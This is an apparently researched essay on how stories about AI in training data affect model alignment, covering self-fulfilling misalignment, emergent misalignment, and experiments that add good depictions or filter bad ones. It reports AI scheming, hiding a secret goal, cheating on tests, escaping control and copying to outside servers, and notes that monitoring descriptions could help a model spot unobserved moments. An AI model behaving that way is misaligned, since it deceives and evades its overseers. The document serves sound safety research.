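Some of the evidence that language models learn characters comes from odd behaviour. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal and let the model continue. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it. However, the opening words already presupposed a secret goal, so the result suggests that the model draws on familiar depictions when it has to portray a scheming AI, but not that it usually portrays one.

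Measurements inside models are stronger evidence. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues of GPT-4o versions that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, an effect called emergent misalignment. One internal pattern strongly influenced the harmful behaviour. Amplifying it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

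The characters a model draws on need not be AIs. Claude has sometimes written as if it were human. It has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. If models also draw on human characters, depictions of AIs are only part of what shapes their conduct. A developer who removed every fictional robot from the training text would still leave in human villains such as Iago.

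The formula is also incomplete. It treats training as evidence about which character is speaking, which Marks and colleagues think is somewhat too strong, partly because training can also teach a model new abilities. They suggest that a model might continue a plot as well as a character, so that a helpful assistant turns bad because that seems to be what happens next in the story. *Social Priors* (2026) found that descriptions of the people who use AI were enough to change how much a model trusted and cooperated with others. Training on text about misaligned AIs produced a different pattern of changes. Internal patterns associated with characters varied with the model's trust and cooperation but did not causally explain them. A story in which an AI serves a cruel owner may therefore teach a model something about owners as well as about AIs.

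### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

The idea that language models play characters became popular through *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by a writer known as janus. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that earlier theorists had imagined AIs that pursue goals, follow orders or answer questions. Janus argued that language models instead simulate whatever characters and events the text calls for.

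In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, proposed in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that models trained on predictions of AI misbehaviour may become more likely to misbehave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the supposed mechanism in similar terms: text about AI risk shapes a model's predictions of how AIs behave, and the model then behaves in line with them.

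Three months later, nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that the assistant began as a character about whom the training text contained almost nothing, and that writing about AI then helps define that character. This includes writing by safety researchers who expect AI to turn against people. Tice and colleagues, who ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in pretraining, credit all three writers and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as major influences. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

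The best-known sceptical reply is *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, a scenario about AI escaping human control. It argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining. For example, Claude does not behave like the Terminator, and it seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, although most internet text shows little concern for the subject. The group also expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to become more important, and to teach models to pursue success at the expense of other things, whatever stories they were trained on.

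Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection with rough numbers in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay. His toy model has one good character and one bad one, and more discussion of AI risk shifts their relative weight by "a couple bits or so". A two-bit shift towards the bad character would multiply its odds by four, raising its weight from 10 per cent, for example, to about 31. Hubinger argued that post-training has an effect many orders of magnitude larger. If it divided those odds by a million, the bad character's weight would be negligible whether it started at 10 or 31 per cent.

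This argument works only if the two characters behave differently during post-training. In the character formula, each training example multiplies the odds between two characters by how many times more likely one is than the other to give the right answer. A rude or openly dangerous character is unlikely to give polite, careful answers, so it soon loses weight. A schemer who behaves well under observation is about as likely to give them as an honest assistant, so the same examples barely change the odds between those two. Earlier depictions could still matter for that choice, and in situations that post-training never covers. Vivek Hebbar, who replied to Hubinger, doubted that training updates the odds in such an orderly way, and thought the argument about post-training at best halved the worry.

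AI Futures Project also describes any single story as a tiny part of the training data. That is a good reason for novelists and researchers not to censor themselves, but it does not apply to a developer, who can add millions of documents or remove whole categories. The group accepts this distinction and recommends cleaning the training data if the effect proves real. It also points out that a real effect would be good news, because a developer could then supply a million stories of AIs cooperating with humans.

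In another comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Sam Marks similarly doubted that keeping hostile depictions of AI out of public view would do much to prevent harm. But in 2026 he and his co-authors recommended adding stories of admirable AIs to training data.

### A toy count

If models copy the proportions they see, simple arithmetic gives a first answer to whether a developer should add good depictions or remove bad ones. In a hypothetical example, a model has seen AIs face the same choice 100 times, acting badly in 45 cases and well in 55. The model would then misbehave 45 per cent of the time when it faces that choice.

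| Change to the training text | Bad acts | Good acts | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| Add 40 good acts | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Remove 40 bad acts | 5 | 55 | 8% |
| Add 440 good acts | 45 | 495 | 8% |
| Remove 40 acts at random | 27 | 33 | 45% |
| Remove all 100 acts | 0 | 0 | No answer |

Selective removal lowers the share of bad acts far more per document than adding good acts does. Removing 40 bad acts leaves 5 out of 60, or about 8 per cent. To reach the same share by addition, the developer needs 440 new good acts, eleven times as many. The ratio of additions to removals depends only on the target share *q*. It equals (1 − *q*)/*q*, so reaching 1 per cent would take 99 additions for every removal. Removal also becomes more effective as it continues. The first ten removals lower the share by about 6 percentage points and the fourth ten by about 13, whereas each new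 batch of good acts lowers it by less than the one before.

Removing all text about AI, by contrast, leaves the model with nothing specific to learn about how AIs act in this situation, so it relies on general expectations drawn from people, organisations and other machines. If those expectations imply bad behaviour in 30 per cent of such cases, the removal lowers the rate from 45 to 30 per cent and can lower it no further. If they imply 60 per cent, the removal raises the rate from 45 to 60 per cent.

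### What could overturn the count

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, by contrast, adding worked far better than filtering. One likely reason is that their broad filter, unlike the selective removal in the table, also discarded neutral and favourable text. The filtered model still misbehaved less than the unfiltered one, as the count predicts if the model's general expectations are better than its expectations of AIs.

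A direct test would train two models, one on text with only the bad acts removed and the other on text with an equal number of AI documents removed, chosen regardless of content. This would be expensive. Tice and colleagues report that each of their training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The test would also require software that can distinguish stories that endorse a bad act from stories that condemn it.

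The count also assumes that the good acts left after filtering cover the situations that matter. If nearly every document about an AI with access to its own training code shows the AI tampering with it, removing those documents leaves the model with almost no examples of what to do in that situation. Tice and colleagues suggest that their filtered model had this gap. Many of the documents they added describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they supply both information about the situation and a good example. To separate the two, an experimenter could add documents that describe the situation but stop before the AI chooses. If those worked as well as complete documents, the model would have lacked information about the situation rather than good examples.

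Each added document may also have more effect than an ordinary one. For each of their main test questions, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour, all about an AI in a situation similar to the one in the question. A science-fiction novel, by comparison, may contain one relevant choice in 100,000 words. In the toy count, if each new document had the effect of eleven ordinary acts, 40 additions would have as much effect as 40 removals. Experimenters can test this by keeping the number of tokens fixed and varying how closely the documents resemble the test.

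The variety of depictions matters as well as their number. In the Pangolin experiment, 300 paraphrases taught the model something that 300 copies did not, so a thousand near-identical stories may teach a model little more than one would. The apparent source may matter too. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on conflicting descriptions from two invented news outlets, one of which was right 75 per cent of the time. When asked about new chatbots, the model gave the more reliable outlet's description in 92 per cent of cases. The researchers tested only the model's recall, not its behaviour, but synthetic documents could have less effect if they resemble text that has proved unreliable.

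Timing is the easiest factor to test, because researchers can give copies of one partly trained model the same documents at different points in training. Tice and colleagues found that documents added near the end of training changed base models more than documents spread throughout. This favours adding text over removing it, because a developer can place new text last, while removing bad text from the last stage does not undo what the model learned from earlier text.

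All these tests measure what a model does, and none establishes that depictions work by changing how much weight the model gives each character. In the earlier example, a mixture of loyal assistants and schemers did harm in 19 per cent of cases, but a single character who did harm 19 per cent of the time would produce the same result. The two explanations make different predictions about long conversations. After one harmful act, the chance of another would stay at 19 per cent with a single character but rise to about 60 per cent with a mixture, because the first act would suggest that a schemer is speaking.

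## Adding good depictions compared with removing bad ones

In the toy count, removing bad acts took far fewer documents than adding good ones, but when Tice and colleagues trained real models, adding good depictions worked much better. They built all four versions from the earlier comparison: ordinary text (U), extra good depictions (G), extra bad ones (B), and nearly all bad depictions removed (R). The result is harder to interpret because G and R differed in more than whether the researchers added or removed text.

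### How the experiment worked

The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), making them much smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text in pretraining and 50 billion more tokens in midtraining. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, to make the models familiar with the test format.

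Tice and colleagues created the test first and based the synthetic documents on it. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety, and had it write 4,174 dilemmas, each with one good and one bad option. In one dilemma, an AI designing its own successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment rates are averages over eight versions of each question (four wordings, each with the options in both orders).

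Other language models then wrote nearly 15 million documents based on the 2,671 dilemmas that came from articles and podcasts. An AI in a similar situation takes the good option in about half of the documents and the bad option in the rest. The documents include research papers, news reports, lectures and film summaries. Good documents made up about one per cent of model G's training data, and bad documents made up about one per cent of model B's. The other 1,503 dilemmas came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the training also affects a model's choices in dilemmas the documents don't cover.

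The researchers built R by filtering its training data with a list of keywords. They removed any document that mentioned "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or a general AI term such as "LLM". They also removed documents that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The list flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining text. The researchers replaced these documents with random ones from the remaining text, so R was trained on as many tokens as U.

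### The main result

The table gives the misalignment rates before post-training.

| Training text | Dilemmas with matching documents | Held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (U) | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text filtered out (R) | 31% | 22% |
| Bad documents added (B) | 51% | 40% |
| Good documents added (G) | 9% | 6% |

Good documents cut the rate on matching dilemmas by 36 percentage points, and filtering cut it by 14. Bad documents raised it by 6 points on those dilemmas and had no visible effect on the held-out ones. Tice and colleagues concluded that the presence of good depictions matters more than the absence of bad ones.

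Filtering did help, however. Random guessing would have picked the bad option 50 per cent of the time, but the filtered model's rates were 31 and 22 per cent, so its general training apparently favoured the good option. The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, which is the experiment's best evidence that existing depictions of AI do some harm. However, the filter also changed the amount of training text about other subjects, such as software and the armed forces.

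The ordinary model's 45 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it shows only a weak preference for the good option. Part of the score may come from a tendency to choose options by their position, which was strongest in this model. Because the researchers asked every question in both orders, this tendency pulls the score towards 50 per cent. The effect is probably small, since with most of the wordings the models picked the first option between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, a true misalignment rate of 43 per cent would appear as 45 per cent.

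### Adding the documents late

In the main comparison, Tice and colleagues trained models B and G on the synthetic documents throughout. They also trained versions that received the documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra stage of one billion tokens at the end. The late versions allow a cleaner comparison in one respect, because they shared their pretraining with the ordinary model, whereas models B and G received their ordinary text in a different order.

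The next table covers the dilemmas with matching documents. The changes in log-odds are relative to the ordinary model's rate of 44.7 per cent.

| When the model read the documents | Rate with bad documents | Change in log-odds | Rate with good documents | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8% | +0.24 | 9.2% | −2.08 |
| Midtraining only | 67.2% | +0.93 | 6.0% | −2.54 |
| Final stage only | 73.5% | +1.23 | 0.9% | −4.49 |

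Bad documents therefore had a stronger effect than the main result implies. In the final stage, they raised the misalignment rate to about 73 per cent with a tenth as much synthetic text. They also raised the rate on the held-out dilemmas from 40 to 68 per cent. Good documents in the final stage lowered that rate to 0.6 per cent.

The larger effects may be due partly to the concentration of synthetic documents, not only to timing. These documents made up half of the text in the final stage, compared with about one per cent in the other versions. The experiment also did not measure how much the additional training itself contributed, because it had no comparison model trained on an extra billion tokens of ordinary text.

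The misalignment rate of the model trained with bad documents throughout fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad documents in its text had not changed. The drop is puzzling, and Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain it. If they had stopped before midtraining, bad documents would have looked more harmful and the contrast with good ones less striking.

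### What remains of the asymmetry

On the log-odds scale, good documents had about 8.5 times the effect of bad ones when they were included throughout training, 2.7 times when they were included in midtraining, and 3.6 times when they were included in the final stage. Good depictions had the larger effect in all three cases, but most of the contrast in the main result depends on one unusual model.

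The comparison also depends on the scale used. In the final stage, bad documents raised the rate by 29 percentage points and good ones lowered it by 44, only 1.5 times as much. Percentage points understate the effect of the good documents because the rate was already close to zero.

Log-odds, however, are less reliable at such low rates. A rate of 0.9 per cent means the model picked the bad option in about 24 of 2,671 dilemmas, so a few unusual questions could change it noticeably. But the asymmetry does not depend on the rate being this low. If the rate had been 4 per cent, good documents would still have had about 2.4 times the effect of bad ones. The two effects would have been equal only if the good documents had left the rate at about 19 per cent.

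The relevant comparison for a developer is between adding good documents and filtering out bad ones. Filtering changed the log-odds by −0.59. Adding good documents throughout training had about 3.5 times that effect, and adding them in the final stage had more than seven times.

The remaining asymmetry between good and bad documents may come partly from how the language models wrote them. Many of the bad documents do not endorse the behaviour they depict. One sample textbook chapter is a "cautionary case study" with a disclaimer that it does not endorse deception, and a sample research paper discusses safeguards against the misconduct it describes. In a sample film summary, an AI hides part of its reasoning because it believes it can do more good if it keeps running. A model could learn from such documents that AIs deceive people, but also that people see this as a failure that should be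 prevented. The good documents contain no conflict between what the AI does and what the writer approves of.

Another possible reason is that the good documents were newer to the model, because ordinary text already contained a great deal about dangerous AI and very little about AIs that behave well in a crisis. But how surprising each choice was can't be the whole explanation. The ordinary model was almost evenly split between the two options, and given how the loss is calculated, a bad choice should have changed the model slightly more than a good one.

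### After post-training

The researchers then post-trained all the models in the same way, following part of the recipe for Olmo 3. They used about two million example conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the rates on dilemmas with matching documents, first with no further instruction and then with a prompt telling the model it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

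| Training text | No further instruction | Told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 34% |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Bad documents throughout | 27% | 21% |
| Bad documents in midtraining | 45% | 42% |
| Bad documents in the final stage | 46% | 43% |
| Good documents throughout | 13% | 9% |
| Good documents in midtraining | 24% | 14% |
| Good documents in the final stage | 15% | 9% |

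The model that had read bad documents throughout training now behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, the exposure has to come early, because models that read the bad documents late remained worse than the ordinary model. The unexplained improvement during midtraining, before post-training began, could also be part of the reason.

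Good documents still had an advantage after post-training, but a smaller one. The model trained on them in the final stage had the lowest rate before post-training, 0.9 per cent, and rose to 15 per cent afterwards. Tice and colleagues attribute such rises to a mismatch between the subjects of post-training and the test. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests from users, while the test concerned AIs that deceive people or seek power.

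The contrast between good and bad depictions also became less consistent, and a short instruction in the prompt changed it considerably. Among models trained on the documents in midtraining and given no further instruction, bad documents raised the rate by 10 percentage points and good documents lowered it by 11. On the log-odds scale, these changes were nearly symmetrical, at +0.41 and −0.52. When the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the changes were +0.37 and −1.15, so good documents again had about three times the effect.

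Models trained without these documents can also reach low rates. Tice and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which picked the bad option in 15 per cent of cases with no further instruction, about the same as their own model with good documents included throughout training. Olmo 3 had read roughly ten times as much text and had a fuller post-training, including reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Still, the result suggests that good documents could help less when a developer's post-training already works well.

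The good documents also gave no consistent protection against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly harmful when the researchers trained them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

### Filtering and adding together

A developer can use both methods. When Tice and colleagues added good documents to filtered text throughout training, the misalignment rate before post-training was 4 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when they added them to unfiltered text. They called this a marginal gain that did not justify the complexity of filtering.

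The gain is small in percentage points, but filtering lowered the log-odds by 0.84 when good documents were present and by only 0.59 when they were not. Filtering therefore seems to have had an effect that the good documents did not. The pattern was similar for documents in midtraining, where filtering reduced the rate from 6.0 to 2.3 per cent, but it reversed in the final stage, where the rate was 2.8 per cent with filtering and 0.9 per cent without.

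After post-training, the advantage of filtering mostly disappeared. With no further instruction, the rate was 16 per cent for filtering plus good documents throughout and 13 per cent for good documents alone. With the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 7 and 9 per cent respectively. These differences are small and inconsistent, so developers who add good documents have little reason to use this filter as well.

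Adding documents is cheap. Generating a billion tokens cost about $500, compared with about $35,000 to train one model from start to finish. But the added documents somewhat reduced the models' ability. Average scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 49 per cent for the ordinary model to 45 per cent with good documents throughout training and 47 per cent with good documents added late, while filtering reduced them only to 48 per cent. Bad documents throughout training lowered the average to 46 per cent, so the loss probably came from adding so much text of this kind, or from the changed order of the ordinary text, rather than from the documents' moral content.

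Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering. Detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for example, could help a model work out when nobody is watching. They suggest developers could add good depictions, put existing bad ones in a more helpful context, and remove only the most harmful material.

### Does presence matter more than absence?

These results are weak evidence for a general rule about presence and absence, because the filter removed more than bad depictions. The researchers designed it to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the training text. To do this, they accepted many false alarms. Common triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks". The filter removed a news report on a university discussion of military ethics and a podcast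 transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking.

The filter worked more like the developer in the toy count who removes every act by an AI than the one who removes 40 bad acts. Tice and colleagues chose this approach to be confident that almost no negative portrayals remained, and wrote that it was probably unsuitable for commercial models. The experiment doesn't show whether a precise filter that kept the favourable and neutral text would have done better, or no better because so little favourable text existed.

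A personality test supports the idea that the filtered model lacked information. Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an AI and measured how often it chose answers that indicated manipulativeness, narcissism or psychopathy. The filtered model scored worse than the ordinary one, and closer to chance. The researchers thought this probably reflected a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. Filtering improved the model's choices in one test and made them worse in another, which suggests that it did more than remove a bad influence.

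The good documents, by contrast, had an advantage because they covered the same situations as the test. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may be the main reason these documents outperformed the fictional stories about good AIs that the team also tried. It also complicates the comparison with filtering, because one model was trained on material written for the test, while filtering had removed most of what the other might have learned about the subject.

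The held-out dilemmas only partly address this concern. No document matched them, yet good documents lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model must have learned more than the answers to particular questions. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of dilemmas, in the same format and with many of the same themes. A model that had read about an AI reporting a security flaw in one setting could apply this almost directly to a flaw in another. OpenAI later found that good and bad documents often had similar effects on tests that were less like the documents.

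The dilemmas are also easy for a model that can identify what they test. GPT-5.2, a far more capable OpenAI model, picked the bad option less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model trained with good documents in the final stage matched the score of less than 1 per cent without any post-training. It may have learned that an AI picks whichever option looks more responsible, which would be useful but would fall well short of the judgement needed when the responsible option is unclear.

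A few dilemmas are unclear in this way. In one, an AI has information that would help another AI solve a safety problem, but can share it only through a channel it isn't permitted to use. Sharing the information counts as the good option in the test, but GPT-5.2 chose to stay within its permissions. Many developers would prefer GPT-5.2's answer.

Many of the good documents also describe misconduct, because the researchers asked the writing models to explain why the AI rejected the bad option. In one science fiction sample, an AI that has escaped human control considers seizing power but decides to reflect on its purpose instead. In a sample lecture, an AI that has already copied itself to outside servers refuses a foreign government's offer of computing power, partly to protect its independence.

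Model G was therefore trained on more text about AI misconduct than the ordinary model, but it behaved much better. This counts against the idea that a model has to be ignorant of bad behaviour to avoid it. It does not show that good depictions would work as well if they didn't also show the bad option.

On this evidence, a developer has good reason to choose cheap, targeted documents over a crude keyword filter. But the experiment did not test whether adding a good depiction has more influence than removing an equally relevant bad one.

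### One training run for each model

Tice and colleagues trained each version of the model only once. They could not afford to repeat runs with different random starting points, so they don't know how much the scores might have varied. The margins of error in their paper, usually one or two percentage points, cover only the variation between the eight versions of each question. They cite other work suggesting that training gives fairly stable results, but their own unexplained midtraining result is a reason for caution.

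The large differences are still hard to attribute to luck. Six models were trained on good documents, at three points in training and with or without filtering. Before post-training, their misalignment rates on matching dilemmas were all between 0.9 and 9.2 per cent, far below the ordinary model's 45 per cent. The smaller differences are less certain, including the rise from 45 to 51 per cent when bad documents were included throughout training, and the gap between 13 and 16 per cent after post-training.

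In the first draft of their paper, which they posted in December 2025, Tice and colleagues added good documents only to filtered text and bad ones only to ordinary text, so the comparison mixed the effects of filtering and adding documents. They reported rates of 41 per cent for the ordinary model, 61 per cent with bad documents and 4 per cent with good ones. The later version separated the two treatments and reached the same broad conclusion.

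The rates after post-training changed more between the two versions. In the draft, with no further instruction, the ordinary model picked the bad option in 46 per cent of cases, and the model with good documents and filtering did so in 35 per cent. For the closest equivalents in the later version, the rates were 35 and 20 per cent. The gap between the two models was fairly stable, at 11 points in the draft and 15 in the later version.

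Tice and colleagues also withdrew another claim from their draft, writing that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". They had reported that after a little extra training on unrelated material, models drifted back towards the behaviour they had learned before post-training. When they repeated the test with much more data, the drift did not appear.

The researchers also acknowledge that their models were too small for realistic tasks involving long reasoning or tool use, so the test measured which actions the models chose in written scenarios. They also left reinforcement learning out of post-training, although the leading developers now rely on it heavily. A commercial developer would need to know whether the advantage holds in realistic tasks and after reinforcement learning.

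### Could a capable model see through the documents?

Another objection concerns models much more capable than these. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum essay whose author calls the argument speculative, points out that the good documents are invented and that nothing else in the training text refers to them. A capable model might recognise them as fabrications and infer that its developers had tried to give it a false picture of the world because they did not trust it. It could then take on a familiar role from fiction, the child who discovers that its parents have lied and turns against them.

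A defender of the method replied by citing a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, who found that the reliability of a document's apparent source made little difference to how well such training worked. The essay's author answered that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, while a developer adding good depictions to pretraining would use billions. Slocum and colleagues also found that beliefs that contradict basic knowledge of the world remain fragile.

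Another commenter doubted that a model would single out these documents, because developers already use synthetic text for many purposes and the model would have to retain details of particular documents long after training on them. The essay's author thought a model might still treat exercises in mathematics or coding differently from documents that make claims about the world.

None of the participants had tested whether good depictions cause resentment, and the models in the experiment were probably too small to reveal it. As a simple precaution, the defender of the method proposed telling the model during training that the stories are synthetic and why they are there. Both sides supported this. The defender expected the explanation not to affect how well the stories work. Researchers could check this by training two copies of a model on the same stories, one with the explanation and one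 without.

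## Bad examples in training: removed, labelled, penalised or left in

Developers who add good documents must still decide what to do about the bad ones already in the training data. They can remove the bad documents, label them, penalise the model for producing text like them, or leave them in. The best choice depends on what a bad example teaches. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus give a model knowledge, abusive forum posts give it a way of talking, and a chat transcript in which the assistant recommends something dangerous shows it misconduct in its own role.

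### Removing dangerous knowledge

Removal works best on specialised facts. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the text used to train models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their software flagged any document that contained two or more words from a list of specialist terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a small classifier to put harmless ones back in the last stage of training.

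The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject when they could not compare the possible answers, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Those safeguards suppress knowledge that the model still has, so a little training brings it back, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning. One of the strongest of these safeguards failed quickly even when the extra training used only ordinary Wikipedia articles.

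Models trained on filtered data can still use information given to them later. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. None of the defences the team tried, alone or together, withstood an attacker who combined extra training with such passages.

The team also tried adding documents, and got the opposite result to Tice and colleagues. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with false information and mixed these versions into the last stage of training. Filtering alone had worked, but adding the false documents gave no convincing further improvement and often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material. The team suspected that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

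### Why removal works less well on behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on knowledge because precise facts come from a small number of documents. A model needs no such facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime. It can learn to follow instructions from almost any text, whereas it cannot work out a laboratory procedure from novels and cookery books. Once it follows instructions, it will follow harmful ones too, unless it is taught to tell them from harmless ones. Removing every harmful request from its training text also removes the examples it could learn this from.

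*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence for this. The researchers scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained them briefly on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and retested them. The model first trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 43.8 per cent for the model first trained only on harmless text.

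The difference is only five points, and the harmless selection was probably less varied in other ways too. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of model in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* and found that training on safe text alone produced the least safe of four base models. But the other three had also been trained on refusals and rewritten harmful text, so their advantage shows the value of adding such material. It doesn't establish that removing harmful text made the model less safe, and the filtered model of Tice and colleagues chose the harmful option less often than their ordinary one.

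### When some toxic text helps

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case against removal. The researchers trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five points, with two models trained at each level. The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, and an automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

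They also tested ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful language. Another, called steering, finds patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, and shifts the activity away from toxicity while the model writes. The table gives average toxicity on Toxigen, one of the two collections.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
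|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the model more toxic without correction, but with any of the corrections, the model trained on them was less toxic than the clean one. Toxicity after steering was lowest when the posts made up about ten per cent of the training data. It rose again with larger shares but stayed below that of the clean model.

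The bottom row exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model, so comparing those two is fairer. The 4chan model's toxicity score was still much lower, at 8.2 compared with 19.8 for the clean model.

Li and colleagues explain this result by how models store concepts. A model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity with patterns it also uses for other concepts, so steering it away from toxicity disrupts those too. Training on more toxic text gives toxicity a more distinct pattern. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately in a model trained with 4chan posts than in one trained without them, but only by about one percentage point on average.

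The results are less clear for deliberate attacks. With strong steering, attackers' prompts succeeded 46 per cent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the 4chan model. On 200 prompts, that is 92 successes versus 77, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also concerned abusive language, and a model may need fewer examples to recognise an insult than a deceptive plan. Still, Tice and colleagues saw something similar with AI misconduct. After post-training, the model trained on bad documents throughout behaved better than the ordinary one.

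### Labelling bad text

A label lets a model learn from bad text without treating it as normal. Suppose the developer in the earlier toy example marks 40 bad acts with a special token instead of deleting them. A model that learns the distinction perfectly would behave as well in unmarked cases as if the acts had been deleted, but it could still recognise them.

In 2023, Tomek Korbak and colleagues pretrained very small models using scores of how well each piece of text matched human preferences. Maini and colleagues report that these models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preference only in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which adds a sentence before each training text saying whether the text is toxic, then prompts the trained model with the non-toxic version of that sentence. This cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on Toxigen, but only from 31.2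 to 30.1 on another set of prompts.

Maini and colleagues went further and rewrote harmful web pages so that the context served as a label. One page was little more than the caption to a postcard of a lynching. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what happened and why it was wrong. For the most harmful pages, the team wrote dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why, then turned these dialogues into educational articles. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after the extra mathematics training.

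| Training text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Harmless text only | 43.8% |
| Harmless text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tokens added, with a search that avoids them | 8.4% |

In the last row, the team also scattered a special warning token through harmful passages. As the model writes, the software looks one token ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that token. The model had to learn the association early. When the team introduced the token only in fine-tuning, the compliance rate was about 30 per cent.

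Only part of this improvement comes from labelling. Rewriting lowered the rate by about 10 points from the harmless-only model. Refusals and moral education, which both supply new examples of good conduct, lowered it by nearly 14 more. The team added each method to the previous ones, so the table cannot show how much any of them would have lowered the rate alone.

Sam and colleagues varied when they added the same safety material to the training text. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those whose first 20 or 60 per cent of training used only safe text. The search that avoids warning tokens worked best when the tokens were in the training text from the start. A developer who relies on labels therefore has a reason to introduce them early, even if other safety material can wait.

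### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also label demonstrations. They sometimes have to train on examples that mix useful skills with bad habits, such as those of an assistant that programs well but cheats on tests. Two 2025 papers, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Wichers and colleagues, described inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to misbehave to the prompt during training. When developers leave out the instruction after training, the model misbehaves less than one trained on the same examples without the instruction.

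The character formula suggests why. In the earlier example, a harmful act was 15 times as likely from the schemer as from the loyal assistant, so one such act raises the schemer's weight from 0.2 to about 0.79. If the prompt had asked for harm, and the loyal assistant would then have complied 70 per cent of the time and the schemer 75 per cent, the same act would raise the schemer's weight only to about 0.21. Because the instruction explains the act, the act is only weak evidence of the assistant's character. The short explanations that helped children understand a television episode also changed how viewers interpreted a bad act, although they did not ask for the act to happen.

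O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether documents could prepare a model for this. (Kyle O'Brien is also the first author of *Deep Ignorance*.) They invented a token with no prior meaning to stand for a quarantined research setting. During midtraining, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly inside this setting and normally outside it. After training it on ordinary conversations, they trained it on 18,447 exchanges in which an assistant gives risky financial, medical or sporting advice, with a prompt placing the assistant in quarantine. They then tested it without the token.

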